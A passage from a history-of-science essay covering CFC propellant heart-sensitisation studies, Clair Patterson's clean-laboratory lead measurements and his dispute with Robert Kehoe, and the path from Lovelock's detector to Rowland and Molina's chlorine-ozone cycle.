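Later, larger studies were more reassuring. In 1983 Leuschner and colleagues reported no adverse effects in dogs that breathed 5,000 parts per million for six hours a day over 90 days, or in rats at 10,000 parts per million. Maltoni and colleagues exposed rats for 104 weeks and mice for 78 weeks and found no evidence of cancer.

### Propellants and the heart

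In 1967 young Americans began to die after inhaling concentrated propellant from spray cans to get high. They were often healthy, they died within minutes, and their autopsies usually showed no cause. Alex Azar of Haskell Laboratory said the first deaths were a surprise because toxicologists knew these gases for their low toxicity.

His colleagues suspected that the propellants made the heart abnormally sensitive to adrenaline, the hormone that speeds it up during fright or exertion. They first injected conscious dogs with adrenaline in ordinary air to check that it was safe on its own. The dogs then breathed a propellant for five minutes before a second injection, while the researchers recorded their heartbeats. Five of the 12 dogs that breathed 5 percent CFC-12 developed a dangerous heart rhythm. None of six dogs developed one when they breathed 2.5 percent for six hours a day over five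 days, which suggests that concentration matters much more than total time. CFC-11, another common propellant, affected 41 percent of dogs at a concentration of only 1 percent.

The researchers also tried to make the dogs produce their own adrenaline, because an injection is not the same as a fright. They played recordings of sirens, gongs and jet take-offs to dogs breathing 80 percent propellant and 20 percent oxygen. Two of 12 dogs on CFC-11 had a serious disturbance, but none of 12 on CFC-12 did. In a treadmill test, one of six dogs breathing about 10 percent CFC-12 had a serious disturbance.

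Willard Harris, a cardiologist at the University of Illinois, thought the danger was broader. He and his student George Taylor had found that mice given three breaths of propellant developed a severely slowed or blocked heartbeat when they were later short of oxygen. Several laboratories could not repeat the result. Azar said that his untreated mice developed the same heart trouble when deprived of air, and Harris replied that his critics had cut off the air too completely for the test to work. Harris's monkey experiment is much harder to dismiss. All 14 monkeys breathing a propellant mixture that contained 61 percent oxygen developed abnormal beats, after an average of 39 seconds, but six of seven monkeys breathing pure nitrogen for three minutes did not.

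Participants at the conference also debated whether propellants in inhalers were killing asthma patients. British researchers had linked a rise in asthma deaths to growing use of the inhalers. A physician from the drug company Riker Laboratories replied that asthma deaths in the United States had fallen while inhaler sales rose sharply, and calculated that one puff was only about half a percent of a deep breath. The National Research Council reports that later reviewers discounted the link because the dose was so small, although one prominent researcher still thought propellants might have contributed.

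Ordinary use of a spray can caused far less exposure than sniffing. Azar's group sprayed hair spray and antiperspirant in a small bathroom and measured the air in front of the user's face. During normal use, the concentration stayed well below 0.1 percent. Emptying a can with the door closed and the fan off raised the concentration above that level, but it took 4 to 11 minutes and left a mist too thick to see through.

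Toxicologists had earlier clues to the effect on the heart. In 1911 Levy and Lewis had shown that chloroform could make a cat's heart fail in response to adrenaline, and other researchers had since found the effect with more than 40 compounds. In 1943 Kehoe exposed two volunteers to CFC-12, and the one who breathed 11 percent developed an irregular heartbeat and amnesia within about ten minutes. Kehoe did not publish the experiment. Two years later another scientist proposed 10 percent as a workplace limit for the gas. The authorities later lowered this to 0.1 percent, which *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* attributes to good engineering practice and not to concern about toxicity.

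The standard tests were poorly suited to finding this harm. The Underwriters' testers looked for death and damaged organs in guinea pigs that received no adrenaline, and a fatal heart rhythm can leave the organs looking normal. This failure is quite different from missing the effect on ozone, because toxicologists already had the necessary equipment and knew of a mechanism to look for.

### The tests and the growth of production

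The testers set out to study accidents, and their early judgement that CFC-12 has low acute toxicity has held up well. The National Research Council puts the concentration that kills half of exposed animals above 50 percent, and considers sensitisation of the heart the most serious toxic effect. In small studies lasting up to four weeks, people who breathed 0.1 percent CFC-12 showed no ill effects. Replacing sulfur dioxide and ammonia with CFC-12 in kitchen refrigerators very probably saved lives.

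The toxicologists' experiments all tested what happened when someone breathed, swallowed or touched the gas. They ran new tests when a new use brought people into contact with it in a new way, such as through food or hair spray. They did not track the gas after it left the room, and their methods gave them no particular reason to. James Lovelock measured CFCs in open air in the early 1970s, but his work was outside toxicology.

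Meanwhile the amount of gas leaving those rooms grew greatly. CFCs were used in refrigerators from the early 1930s, spray cans from the 1940s, cleaning solvents from the 1950s and plastic foams from the 1960s. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* reports that the number of non-food spray cans doubled between 1960 and 1965, to about 1.45 billion a year. In 1971, three years before chemists published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, John Drysdale of DuPont put American production of fluorocarbons at about 800 million pounds a year, most of it CFCs and closely related compounds. Propellants accounted for 375 million pounds, nearly two pounds for every American, and refrigerants for 250 million.

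At the 1971 conference, Bower reported that researchers in his field had tried to measure how fast CFC-11 reacts with water in a hot solvent, but the reaction was too slow to detect. He presented this stability as an industrial advantage because the gases did not attack the materials around them. The stability also meant that water would break down very little of any gas that escaped.

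## How a geochemist found that "normal" lead levels were not natural, 1948 to 1993

In 1925 Joseph Aub of Harvard and Robert Kehoe, the physician who studied leaded gasoline for its makers, disagreed about whether healthy people naturally carry lead. In *Lead Pollution*, an essay from about 1968, the geochemist Clair Patterson describes how Kehoe won the argument. Aub's methods were too insensitive to detect lead in most people. Kehoe used better ones and found it in ordinary people's food, blood and urine, and other investigators confirmed his results. For about forty years most physicians accepted that some lead in the body was normal. The evidence against this view came from an attempt to date rocks.

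### Dating rocks with lead

In the late 1940s Harrison Brown, a chemist at the University of Chicago, asked two graduate students, Patterson and George Tilton, to date zircons. These are crystals about the size of a pinhead that occur in ordinary igneous rock. A zircon takes in uranium when it forms but almost no lead. The uranium then decays into lead at a known rate, so the amount of lead shows how long the crystal has existed. For uranium-238, which decays into lead-206 with a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, the ratio of atoms after t years is:

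lead-206 / uranium-238 = e^(λt) − 1, where λ ≈ 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

A crystal one billion years old should have about 168 atoms of lead-206 for every 1,000 remaining atoms of uranium-238. If stray lead doubled that count to 336, the calculated age would be nearly 1.9 billion years.

Tilton measured the uranium and Patterson measured the lead, in amounts about 1,000 times smaller than anyone had worked with before. In the oral history *Clair C. Patterson*, Patterson (1995) explained how they checked their results. Brown had found them a granite that formed at the same time as some uranium ore that other scientists had already dated by older methods. From the known age and Tilton's uranium figure, the students could calculate how much lead the zircons should contain, but Patterson kept finding more.

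Few people who measured lead had a check like this. A physician who found lead in a patient's blood could not calculate how much to expect, so he would not have noticed if some of it came from his own laboratory.

Brown had expected the technique to be the hard part. Patterson learned to handle the tiny samples in about a year, but finding the sources of the extra lead took many more years. Lead was in every industrial product he used, and it fell from people's hair and clothing. When he tested a reagent to see whether it was a source, it picked up more lead during the analysis. He solved this problem with simultaneous equations. In the simplest case, the laboratory adds an unknown amount of lead, b, and each gram of reagent contains an unknown amount, x. One gram gives a reading of b + x and two grams give b + 2x, so the difference is x. This works only if b stays the same between runs.

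Patterson moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1952 and applied these methods to a meteorite from Canyon Diablo in Arizona. Iron meteorites contain lead but almost no uranium, so they preserve the mixture of lead isotopes that existed when the solar system formed. Starting from that mixture, he calculated that the Earth is 4.55 billion years old. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* dates the paper reporting this age to 1956.

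### Blanks, isotope dilution and the clean laboratory

A laboratory's own air, reagents and vessels add lead to a sample, and chemists call this added lead the blank. If a sample holds 1 nanogram of lead (a billionth of a gram) and the blank adds 100, the instrument reads 101. A sample with 2 nanograms reads 102, so doubling the real amount raises the reading by only about 1 percent.

Chemists can measure the blank by running the whole procedure without a sample, and then subtract it. But if the blank varies by 5 percent between runs, the corrected result for the first sample could be anything from −4 to 6 nanograms. With a blank of 0.1 nanograms, the readings would be 1.1 and 2.1, and the difference would be clear. A large blank makes very different samples look alike, so lead appears to be everywhere in similar amounts, as one might expect of a natural substance.

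Blanks of this size were ordinary. Moody (1996) reports in *Clean laboratories* that in the late 1960s, scientists at the US National Bureau of Standards measured 0.1 to 0.5 micrograms (100 to 500 nanograms) a day of elements such as lead settling from their laboratory air. Reagents and glassware alone could add several micrograms.

Patterson's laboratory measured lead by isotope dilution. The chemist adds a known quantity of lead that consists almost entirely of one isotope, and dissolves the sample so that the added and original lead mix completely. The chemist then purifies the lead and measures the ratio between its isotopes with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass. About half of ordinary lead is lead-208 and a quarter is lead-206. If the chemist adds 5 nanograms of pure lead-206 and then finds equal amounts of the two isotopes, the sample held 20 nanograms of lead, because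 that much ordinary lead contains 10 nanograms of lead-208 and 5 of lead-206, and the added 5 bring the lead-206 to 10. Spilling half the solution after mixing would not affect the result, because the ratio would stay the same.

Isotope dilution corrects for lead lost during analysis, but it measures contamination, such as lead from the chemist's sleeve, as part of the sample. Burnett (1980) therefore combined it with ultraclean collection and handling in *The Occurrence and Distribution of Ca, Sr, Ba, and Pb*, a thesis from Patterson's laboratory. Even with these precautions, no one could collect plankton without adding lead, so Burnett analysed a single-celled alga one or two centimetres wide as a substitute.

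In an ultraclean laboratory, chemists keep objects containing lead out of the room and use plastic fittings where they can. Fans replace the room's air every few minutes with filtered air, at slightly higher pressure than the air outside so that dust does not drift in. The chemists do the most delicate work in the cleanest of several nested zones. They cover their hair and clothes, wash vessels in acid and purify their own reagents. Patterson was redistilling his reagents by 1957 because he did not trust commercial ones. The chemists also run a blank to see how much lead is still getting in.

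Moody credits such measures with cutting blanks by a factor of 10 to 1,000 or more. Better air filters later brought little further improvement, because most of the remaining contamination came from reagents, laboratory ware and handling.

### Kehoe's three principles

Patterson summarised Kehoe's teaching as three principles: typical lead levels are natural, harm begins at a sharp threshold, and the body excretes as much lead as it absorbs. Patterson was an opponent of Kehoe, and the same essay calls Kehoe's work "defensive propaganda" for the Ethyl corporation, which paid for the work. But Kehoe had evidence for each principle, and some of it was good.

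He argued that natural lead was widespread and that people had always taken it in. In 1930 he went to villages on the Mexican plateau with no mines, factories or water pipes nearby, and collected food, soil, urine and faeces. He estimated that the men there took in 100 to 150 micrograms of lead a day. Blood samples from a later visit averaged about 20 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). That was in the lower third of the American range but not far below the American average of 25.

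Patterson objected that the villagers used lead-glazed pottery and that the early analyses were unreliable. Kehoe had reported the pottery himself, but he thought that old glaze released very little lead and that most of the contamination came from dust on food. If Patterson was right about the pottery, the villagers' lead levels were not a valid reference. Kehoe also said that physicians used "normal" to mean usual, not natural, which was a fair point about language, but a usual level may still be harmful.

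The evidence for a threshold came from factories. Kehoe said he had never seen a case of ordinary lead poisoning in which the patient's blood, before treatment, contained less than about 80 µg/dL of lead. That is strong evidence about the disease that factory doctors recognised. Patterson thought it was circular as evidence about any other harm, because those doctors had defined lead poisoning by its severe symptoms and then found no cases at levels too low to cause them.

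Kehoe measured the lead in healthy men's food and excreta over long periods and found that they excreted about as much as they took in. Patterson pointed out that Kehoe had not measured the lead the men breathed in, although some of them apparently smoked. Even if none of the lead stayed in the body, it could disturb cells as it passed through.

Slow accumulation would also have been hard to detect in a balance experiment. By Patterson's figures, a typical American swallowed 300 to 400 micrograms of lead a day and had a few hundred milligrams in the body. A person who retained only about 14 micrograms a day, or around 4 percent of the lead they swallowed, would accumulate 200 milligrams in 40 years. An experimenter who measured food and excreta to within 5 percent could easily have concluded that intake and excretion were equal.

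### Patterson's case in 1965

Patterson began studying ocean sediments to learn how the continents had developed. Brown persuaded oil companies to pay for the work by suggesting that lead isotopes could help them identify oil-bearing rock. The sediments showed how fast dissolved lead had reached the sea floor over millions of years. Patterson used other scientists' measurements of river water to estimate how fast lead was entering the oceans in his own time, and the rate was about 100 times higher. He didn't trust the river measurements, so he went to sea and collected water at different depths.

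Patterson, working with Mitsunobu Tatsumoto of the US Geological Survey and Tsaihwa Chow of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, found much more lead near the ocean's surface than in deep water. Surface water mixes with deep water very slowly, so the pattern suggested that the extra lead had arrived recently and from above. Patterson calculated that leaded gasoline had put more than enough lead into the air to account for the extra lead.

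He and Tatsumoto then collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen in northern California in the winter of 1962–63. Lead ores formed at different times and from rocks with different amounts of uranium, so their isotope ratios differ and can help trace the source of lead. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary of Patterson's findings from October 1965, states that the lead in the snow matched the lead in Los Angeles air and San Diego gasoline, but not the lead in prehistoric sediment off the California coast. The isotopes alone did not prove that the lead came from gasoline, because another product made from the same ores would have matched too. Together with the tonnages and the ocean profiles, they made a strong case that it did.

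Finding the natural level of lead in people was harder because no one had measured it. Patterson reasoned from barium, a metal that resembles calcium. Living things need calcium and absorb it more readily than barium. Using data from researchers studying radioactive fallout, Patterson showed that the ratio of barium to calcium was about 100 times lower in the human body than in rock. Lead also tends to accumulate where calcium does, and most of the body's lead is in bone. Yet the ratio of lead to calcium was about the same in people as in rock, so he inferred that people carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead.

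This was an argument by analogy, and he had only poor measurements of lead in bone to use. Burnett later found a similar but more complicated process in the sea. Lead first collected on the surfaces of algae. Its ratio to calcium then fell as calcium passed into the algae's cells and on to the animals that ate them.

Patterson also estimated how much lead reached the bloodstream from each source. The distinction between swallowing and absorbing matters because about 95 percent of swallowed lead leaves in the faeces, while about 40 percent of inhaled lead enters the blood. Caltech gives his figures in micrograms absorbed per day:

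| Source | Natural conditions (inferred) | Americans around 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Smoking a pack and a half a day | none | 10 |

A city resident who did not smoke absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Some of the lead in food also came from gasoline, because lead from exhaust settled on crops, and some from the solder in cans.

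The average American's blood contained about 25 µg/dL of lead. Patterson compared this with a poisoning threshold of 50 to 80 µg/dL and a natural level that might be about 0.25 µg/dL. A physician who knew only the usual range and the threshold would have considered a patient at 25 µg/dL average and comfortably below the threshold. Patterson's comparison showed that the same patient might have 100 times the natural level of lead and was only a factor of two or three below the threshold. He concluded that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult."

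The paper was most convincing about where the lead came from. Patterson had no measurements of illness or impairment in people with blood lead levels of 25 µg/dL, so he could show that their exposure was unnatural but not how much it harmed them.

### The replies

Kehoe answered within weeks. He thought Patterson deserved a respectful hearing on the oceans but did not know enough about biology. He accepted that modern people took in considerably more lead than primitive people did, and that exposure could one day become dangerous. But he thought the question was whether present amounts strained the body's ability to cope. He said that five surveys since 1927 had found no sign of a threat, and that the lead in Americans' blood and urine had not risen in thirty years.

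That last claim was a problem for anyone who blamed gasoline, because drivers were burning far more of it. One possible explanation is that exposure from other sources had fallen, and Caltech's summary mentions that farmers had begun replacing lead arsenate insecticides with organic ones.

In 1965, the US Public Health Service published the latest of the surveys, which covered three cities. The service carried it out with California's health department and with companies that made and used lead additives, and Kehoe was one of the main authors. The survey found that blood lead levels were within the accepted range, meaning the range physicians were used to seeing, and did not point to a danger of poisoning.

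According to Patterson, he persuaded California's governor in 1966 to have the state's health officials reconsider. In their 1967 report, they used the same data but concluded instead that leaded gasoline was the source of lead in city air and had raised the lead in city residents' blood. Two California scientists, John Goldsmith and Alfred Hexter, then published the relationship between lead in air and lead in blood, and Kehoe disputed it in print.

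Patterson had little respect for the Public Health Service, though it had helped fund his research. He noted that in 1959 it had raised the recommended limit for lead in gasoline. It had also found no harm in a limit of 7 parts per million for lead on apples, while Kehoe's own data implied that food with 1.5 parts per million would cause poisoning within months.

He says in his essay that the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding him, and in his oral history he adds that the oil companies tried to get the Atomic Energy Commission to do the same.

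The lead industry also tried to influence public opinion. In April 1968 the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* devoted an issue to lead, with an article by Patterson. The Lead Industries Association (1968) called the issue "misleading and extremely objectionable" in a letter to its directors, *"Scientist and Citizen" Publication Report on Lead Intoxication and LIA's Reaction*. On the advice of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, the association had written to the editor. He had informally offered either to print its letter or to send its pamphlet to the magazine's roughly 5,000 readers at the association's expense.

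The magazine's introduction was more even-handed than the letter suggests. According to its writer, experts generally agreed that industry had spread lead through the environment and that large doses were harmful. They disagreed about whether people's lead levels had risen in recent years and whether long exposure to small amounts damaged health. The writer thought no one could yet answer the health question clearly. Researchers began to do so in the 1970s by studying children.

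### Greenland ice

Snow that never melts preserves a record of the air it fell through. Patterson's teams wore plastic suits and gloves washed in acid while they cut blocks about two feet across from the Greenland ice sheet. They shaved off the outer layers with clean saws and melted the blocks in containers they had cleaned in three stages in California. The laboratory water that most chemists treated as pure had about 1,000 times more lead than the snow.

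In 1969 Murozumi, Chow and Patterson reported that lead in Greenland snow had risen about 300-fold since 800 BC. Other laboratories disagreed. Cragin and colleagues (1975) and Herron and colleagues (1977) found much more lead in old Greenland ice and no increase before 1910. Boutron and Lorius (1979) found no increase in Antarctic snow between 1914 and 1974, and concluded that the lead there was natural. Ng (1982), in *Ancient Arctic Ice Does Not Contain Large Excesses of Natural Lead*, compared these results with her own:

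| Study | Location and age | Lead (nanograms per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Murozumi and colleagues | Greenland, 800 BC | Less than 1 |
| Murozumi and colleagues | Greenland, about 1750 | 11 |
| Murozumi and colleagues | Greenland, 1964–65 | 210 |
| Cragin and colleagues | Greenland, 1200 to 1910 | 70, no trend |
| Herron and colleagues | Greenland, 1200 to 1910 | 45, no trend |
| Boutron and Lorius | Antarctica, 1914 to 1974 | 26, no trend |
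| Ng | Greenland, about 5,000 years old | At most 1.6 |
| Ng | Antarctica, about 2,000 years old | At most 1.4 |

Ng, a student in Patterson's laboratory, tested whether drilling had contaminated the narrow ice cores that other groups used. She removed the ice in layers from the outside inwards and measured the lead in each. The amount kept decreasing towards the centre, which meant that lead had soaked in from the surface. Lead that had fallen with the snow should have been about the same in every layer. Even the ice at the centre gave only an upper limit on how much lead the snow had originally contained.

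Contamination during handling could hide a real increase in lead. If handling adds about 70 nanograms per kilogram, a rise from 1 to 11 is measured as a rise from 71 to 81, which is easy to miss given the variation between samples.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the natural level of lead. Both accepted that industry had produced most of the lead in recent Greenland snow. If industry's share was 70 percent, the recent level was a little over 3 times the natural one, but if it was 99.7 percent, the recent level was more than 300 times as high.

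Ng's result was not an independent confirmation. Patterson said that other laboratories took until about 1980 to repeat the snow measurements, and that many of their scientists had trained with him. Boutron ran one of the clean laboratories that Moody later singled out for praise.

### Canned tuna and ancient bones

Contamination had hidden a similar difference in food. In *Lead in Albacore* (1980), Settle and Patterson reported that tuna from cans with lead-soldered seams had 10,000 times the natural concentration of lead, and that analytical error had concealed this for decades. They found that some measurements by government laboratories were wrong by factors of up to 1,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *High lead levels in food cans may be a hazard*. Because of these errors, regulators believed that soldered cans raised the lead in food to only a few times its natural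 level.

Suppose fresh fish contains 1 unit of lead and canned fish contains 10,000, and contamination in the laboratory adds 1,000 to each. The laboratory would measure 1,001 and 11,000 and report an 11-fold increase. A regulator might reasonably conclude that cans added modestly to an already large natural amount.

Ancient bones gave the most direct evidence about people. Settle and Patterson found that typical Americans had 500 times as much lead in their skeletons as Peruvians who had lived 1,800 years earlier in an unpolluted environment. *New mechanisms in lead biodynamics at ultra-low levels* (1993) estimated that the average American had 15 micrograms of lead per gram of bone ash, about 1,000 times the natural level. Patterson's 1965 estimate of 100-fold, which his critics had considered alarmist, was too low by a factor of about ten.

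No one can take blood from people who lived before lead mining, so estimates of natural blood lead are indirect. In 1992 Russell Flegal and Donald Smith estimated the natural level at 0.016 µg/dL. The American average that Patterson used in 1965 was about 1,600 times higher.

### Control animals that already contained lead

Kehoe's untreated guinea pigs turned out to contain lead in 1925, but he could see how it had got there. Later toxicologists compared animals they had given lead with untreated animals, which they assumed were free of it. The untreated animals took in far more lead than they would have in nature, because they ate ordinary feed and lived in ordinary laboratories. Settle and Patterson warned that reagents and nutrients in laboratory studies also contained unrecognised lead.

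How much this distorted an experiment depends on how harm varies with dose. Suppose the natural lead level is 1, the untreated animals are at 500 and the dosed animals are at 1,000. If harm rises in proportion to dose, the experimenter will get the harm per unit of lead roughly right but underestimate the total, because the harm already present at 500 counts as zero. If harm rises mostly below 500 and then levels off, the two groups will look much the same and lead will seem harmless. The experiment cannot find a threshold below 500 in either case, because it includes no animals with levels that low.

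Experiments of this kind could therefore show only what happened when animals got more lead than is typical, not whether typical exposure was safe. *New mechanisms in lead biodynamics at ultra-low levels* argues that toxicologists had never observed how a body works at natural levels of lead, and that unrecognised harm was probably widespread among Americans. One reason it gives is that people become visibly ill with only three to five times the typical amount in their bodies, which makes harm at typical levels plausible but does not measure it. The paper proposes raising rats on a diet with extremely little lead and comparing them with rats that have as much lead as typical Americans.

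## How chlorofluorocarbons were found to destroy ozone, 1957 to 1974

In the late 1960s the British chemist James Lovelock began measuring CFCs in open air to find out where summer haze came from. The toxicologists had not measured the gases there. Lovelock found that they were spreading around the world and apparently not breaking down. Two chemists in California then asked what would eventually destroy the gases.

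### The electron capture detector

Lovelock could measure such small traces because he had invented the electron capture detector. The trade magazine LCGC dates the invention to 1957, but *The Saga of the Electron-Capture Detector* (Ettre and Morris, 2007) describes four stages of development between about 1948 and 1959. The detector began as a device for measuring faint draughts in a study of the common cold. Cigarette smoke disturbed it, and so did tiny amounts of halocarbons, which are carbon compounds containing chlorine, fluorine or similar elements.

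The detector sits at the end of a gas chromatograph, a long narrow tube through which an inert gas carries a sample. Different compounds travel through the tube at different speeds, so they come out one after another. They enter the detector, a small chamber with two electrodes and a radioactive foil. Radiation from the foil knocks electrons off the inert gas, and one electrode collects them, which produces a steady current. When a compound that captures electrons enters, the current falls, and the size of the fall shows how much of the compound is present.

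Chlorine attracts electrons strongly, and a molecule with several chlorine atoms readily captures a slow electron. The molecule often breaks apart and leaves a chloride ion, which is about 65,000 times heavier than the electron. The ion moves so slowly that a positive ion usually neutralises it before it reaches the electrode. Ordinary hydrocarbons capture almost no electrons, so the detector barely responds to them. CFC-11, with three chlorine atoms, gives a very strong signal.

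At first, this effect was a nuisance to Lovelock. In the mid-1950s he injected a sample dissolved in carbon tetrachloride, which has four chlorine atoms, and the current fell to zero. It stayed there for weeks because vapour had soaked into a rubber seal and was slowly leaking out. The chemist Andrea Sella, drawing on Lovelock's recollections, reports that the finished detector was a thousand times more sensitive to halocarbons than Lovelock's earlier argon detector.

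### CFCs as markers of polluted air

Lovelock suspected that haze over rural England and Ireland came from cities and factories. To test this, he needed a way to tell whether air had passed over an industrial region. He chose CFCs because they were stable enough to survive the journey and because, as Lovelock (1971) reasoned in *Atmospheric Fluorine Compounds as Indicators of Air Movements*, gaseous fluorine compounds were unlikely to form naturally.

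On the west coast of Ireland, he found about 50 parts per trillion of CFC-11 (50 molecules in every million million) on clear days and about three times as much on hazy days. The higher readings fitted his idea that the haze was pollution from continental Europe. The clear-day readings were harder to explain, because that air had come in from the Atlantic.

Lovelock applied for a grant to take measurements on a voyage to Antarctica. The referees did not believe anyone could measure parts per trillion and rejected the application, but a programme manager visited his home laboratory and found him an unfunded berth on the research ship *Shackleton*. The ship left in November 1971. He detected CFC-11 in every air sample he tested on the way south, with less in the southern hemisphere than in the northern. The difference was consistent with an industrial source, since about 95 percent of the gas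 came from northern countries.

The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* recounts a conversation between Lovelock and Raymond McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at DuPont. Lovelock had estimated how many tons of CFCs were in the atmosphere, and McCarthy estimated how many tons had escaped since production began. The two figures were about the same, which meant that little or none of the gas had broken down.

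In his 1973 paper on the voyage, Lovelock nevertheless wrote that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard." The history *The Discovery of Global Warming* attributes the remark to a wish not to stir up environmentalists. The remark was also reasonable if it meant that the gases were safe to breathe. The highest reading that Lawrence Hall of Science gives for the voyage is 230 parts per trillion, and the workplace limit for CFC-12 is 0.1 percent, more than four million times higher. But the gases' stability was a reason for confidence only if they could do harm in no other way than by reacting with living things near the ground.

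### What manufacturers knew about persistence

Chemists at the manufacturer 3M were discussing the same property before the *Shackleton* sailed. On 13 September 1971, H. G. Bryce wrote to colleagues about the thesis of a "Dr. Libby" that fluorocarbons had "no natural sink", meaning no natural process removed them. Bryce said in *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons* (1971) that the thesis "obviously demands some attention."

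Bryce first considered dilution. If all the world's annual production, about 2 billion pounds, escaped and mixed into the lowest mile of air, it would add about one part in three billion. At that rate, the concentration would take 3,000 years to reach one part per million. This would reassure anyone worried about poisoning, though Bryce acknowledged that the toxicity figures came from short tests because nobody had lifetime data.

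Bryce then looked for ways the gases might leave the air. A little would dissolve in the ocean. Gamma radiation would break down some of the rest, though perhaps an insignificant amount, and he expected lightning to destroy more. He also thought that CFCs would probably lose their chlorine in the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet radiation is strong, and that ozone would then attack the rest of the molecule. He gave the end products of CFC-12 as carbon dioxide, water, hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride. He concluded that no one had determined how much these processes mattered.

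Bryce had therefore put CFCs, ultraviolet light, chlorine and ozone together in one short passage almost three years before the ozone theory appeared. He treated ozone as something that might help remove CFCs, and did not consider how much ozone would be left.

CFC makers were also paying for environmental research, which Richard Ward of DuPont described in *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report* (1976) while his company was defending its products. Between 1970 and 1974, the industry funded measurements by Lovelock and a study by Taylor and Pitts at the University of California, Riverside. Taylor and Pitts found that CFCs neither contributed to smog nor broke down in it. Camille Sandorfy at the University of Montreal showed that very energetic ultraviolet light could break CFC molecules apart. By early 1974, according to Ward, the industry's scientists expected CFCs to rise high enough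 to meet this light and release chlorine atoms. They thought the chlorine would turn into chloride and eventually return harmlessly to the oceans.

That was correct about where most of the chlorine would end up, but the scientists had overlooked what it would do on the way. They had checked whether CFCs affected smog near the ground, but apparently not whether chlorine affected ozone higher up. By then it was well known that CFCs persisted and that they released chlorine. Still, no one in the industry's programme had imagined that the chlorine could do harm in this way, even though atmospheric chemists were already studying very similar reactions.

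### How catalysts control ozone

About 90 percent of the atmosphere's ozone lies between 10 and 50 kilometres up, mostly in the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light splits ordinary oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms, and each atom can join another oxygen molecule to make ozone (O₃). Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light too, which splits it into O₂ and an oxygen atom, but the atom usually forms ozone again. A lasting loss occurs when an oxygen atom meets an ozone molecule and the two become ordinary oxygen:

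O + O₃ → 2 O₂

This reaction is too slow to explain why the stratosphere contains so little ozone. Paul Crutzen, a meteorologist trained in Stockholm, proposed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides speed it up. They act as catalysts, which take part in a reaction and come out unchanged. According to AIP's *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists* (1995), he traced the nitrogen oxides to nitrous oxide released by microbes in soil and oceans. Nitrous oxide hardly reacts in the lower air, so some of it drifts up to the stratosphere, where it breaks down into reactive nitrogen oxides. Ralph Cicerone, an atmospheric chemist, said no one before Crutzen had realised that reactive chemicals could reach the stratosphere in an inert form.

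Harold Johnston at Berkeley independently warned in 1971 that exhaust from supersonic aircraft could add nitrogen oxides directly to the stratosphere. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Cicerone presented a chlorine version of the cycle at a conference. They considered chlorine from volcanoes and from the planned space shuttle, whose rockets would emit it as they climbed, but not from CFCs, which would eventually release far more chlorine than either source.

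Atmospheric chemists therefore knew by late 1973 that an inert gas could carry a catalyst to the stratosphere and that chlorine could destroy ozone there. Chemists working on CFCs knew that the gases persisted and released chlorine under ultraviolet light.

### Rowland and Molina's search for a sink

Sherwood Rowland, a radiochemist at the University of California, Irvine, had heard about Lovelock's tonnage comparison during a coffee break at a scientific meeting. In 1973 he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission, which funded his laboratory, to let him study what happened to CFC-11 in the atmosphere. The commission agreed on the condition that he use money from his existing grant. Mario Molina joined him that year as a postdoctoral researcher and chose the problem from several that Rowland offered. Neither had much experience with atmospheric chemistry.

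Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, presents their work as a search for whatever would finally remove the molecule. They began with the three processes that remove most gases from the lower atmosphere:

| Process | What it removes | Why CFCs survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown by sunlight | Molecules that absorb the light reaching the ground, such as chlorine gas | CFCs absorb only much shorter wavelengths |
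| Rain | Molecules that dissolve readily, such as hydrogen chloride | CFCs hardly dissolve in water |
| Oxidation | Almost all compounds with carbon–hydrogen bonds | CFC-11 and CFC-12 have no hydrogen |

The oceans and living things did not seem to remove much either, which left the upper atmosphere. CFC-11 absorbs ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 220 nanometres, but oxygen and ozone block everything below 290 nanometres before it reaches the lower air. A molecule has to drift up to about 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, before it meets light that can break it apart.

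Near the top of the atmosphere a CFC molecule would last a few weeks at most, but so few of the molecules are above 30 kilometres at any moment that the average one survives for decades. Rowland and Molina calculated an average lifetime of 40 to 55 years for CFC-11, or up to 75 years with other assumptions about how fast air mixes upward, and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12. The gas would have shown no visible change in a sealed flask in ordinary daylight.

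### One chlorine atom, many ozone molecules

When ultraviolet light strikes a molecule of CFC-12, it breaks off a chlorine atom:

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The fragment can release more chlorine later. Rowland and Molina next asked what would happen to the free atom. It almost always meets ozone and takes one of its oxygen atoms, which makes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then meets a single oxygen atom and gives the chlorine back:

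Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Chlorine and chlorine monoxide both appear once on each side, so they cancel. The net reaction is the same one that slowly destroys ozone in nature, but chlorine speeds it up. Each cycle also uses up an oxygen atom that would probably have become ozone.

Their first estimate had suggested that CFCs would destroy a negligible amount of ozone. CFCs were scarce compared with ozone. In 1971 the northern hemisphere's air contained about 70 parts per trillion of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms per molecule, so it held about 210 parts per trillion of chlorine. Ozone made up about 300,000 parts per trillion of the whole atmosphere. If all of those chlorine atoms came free at once and each destroyed one ozone molecule, about 0.07 percent of the ozone would be lost.

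That estimate was far too low because of the chain reaction. A chlorine atom in the middle stratosphere is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. If it reacts with methane, it takes a hydrogen atom and becomes hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. An atom with a one in 1,000 chance of leaving the cycle on each round would complete about 1,000 rounds on average. This figure is rough because some chlorine monoxide reacts with nitric oxide, which frees the chlorine without the same loss of ozone.

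Turning into hydrogen chloride also removes the atom only temporarily. Hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water, can free it again:

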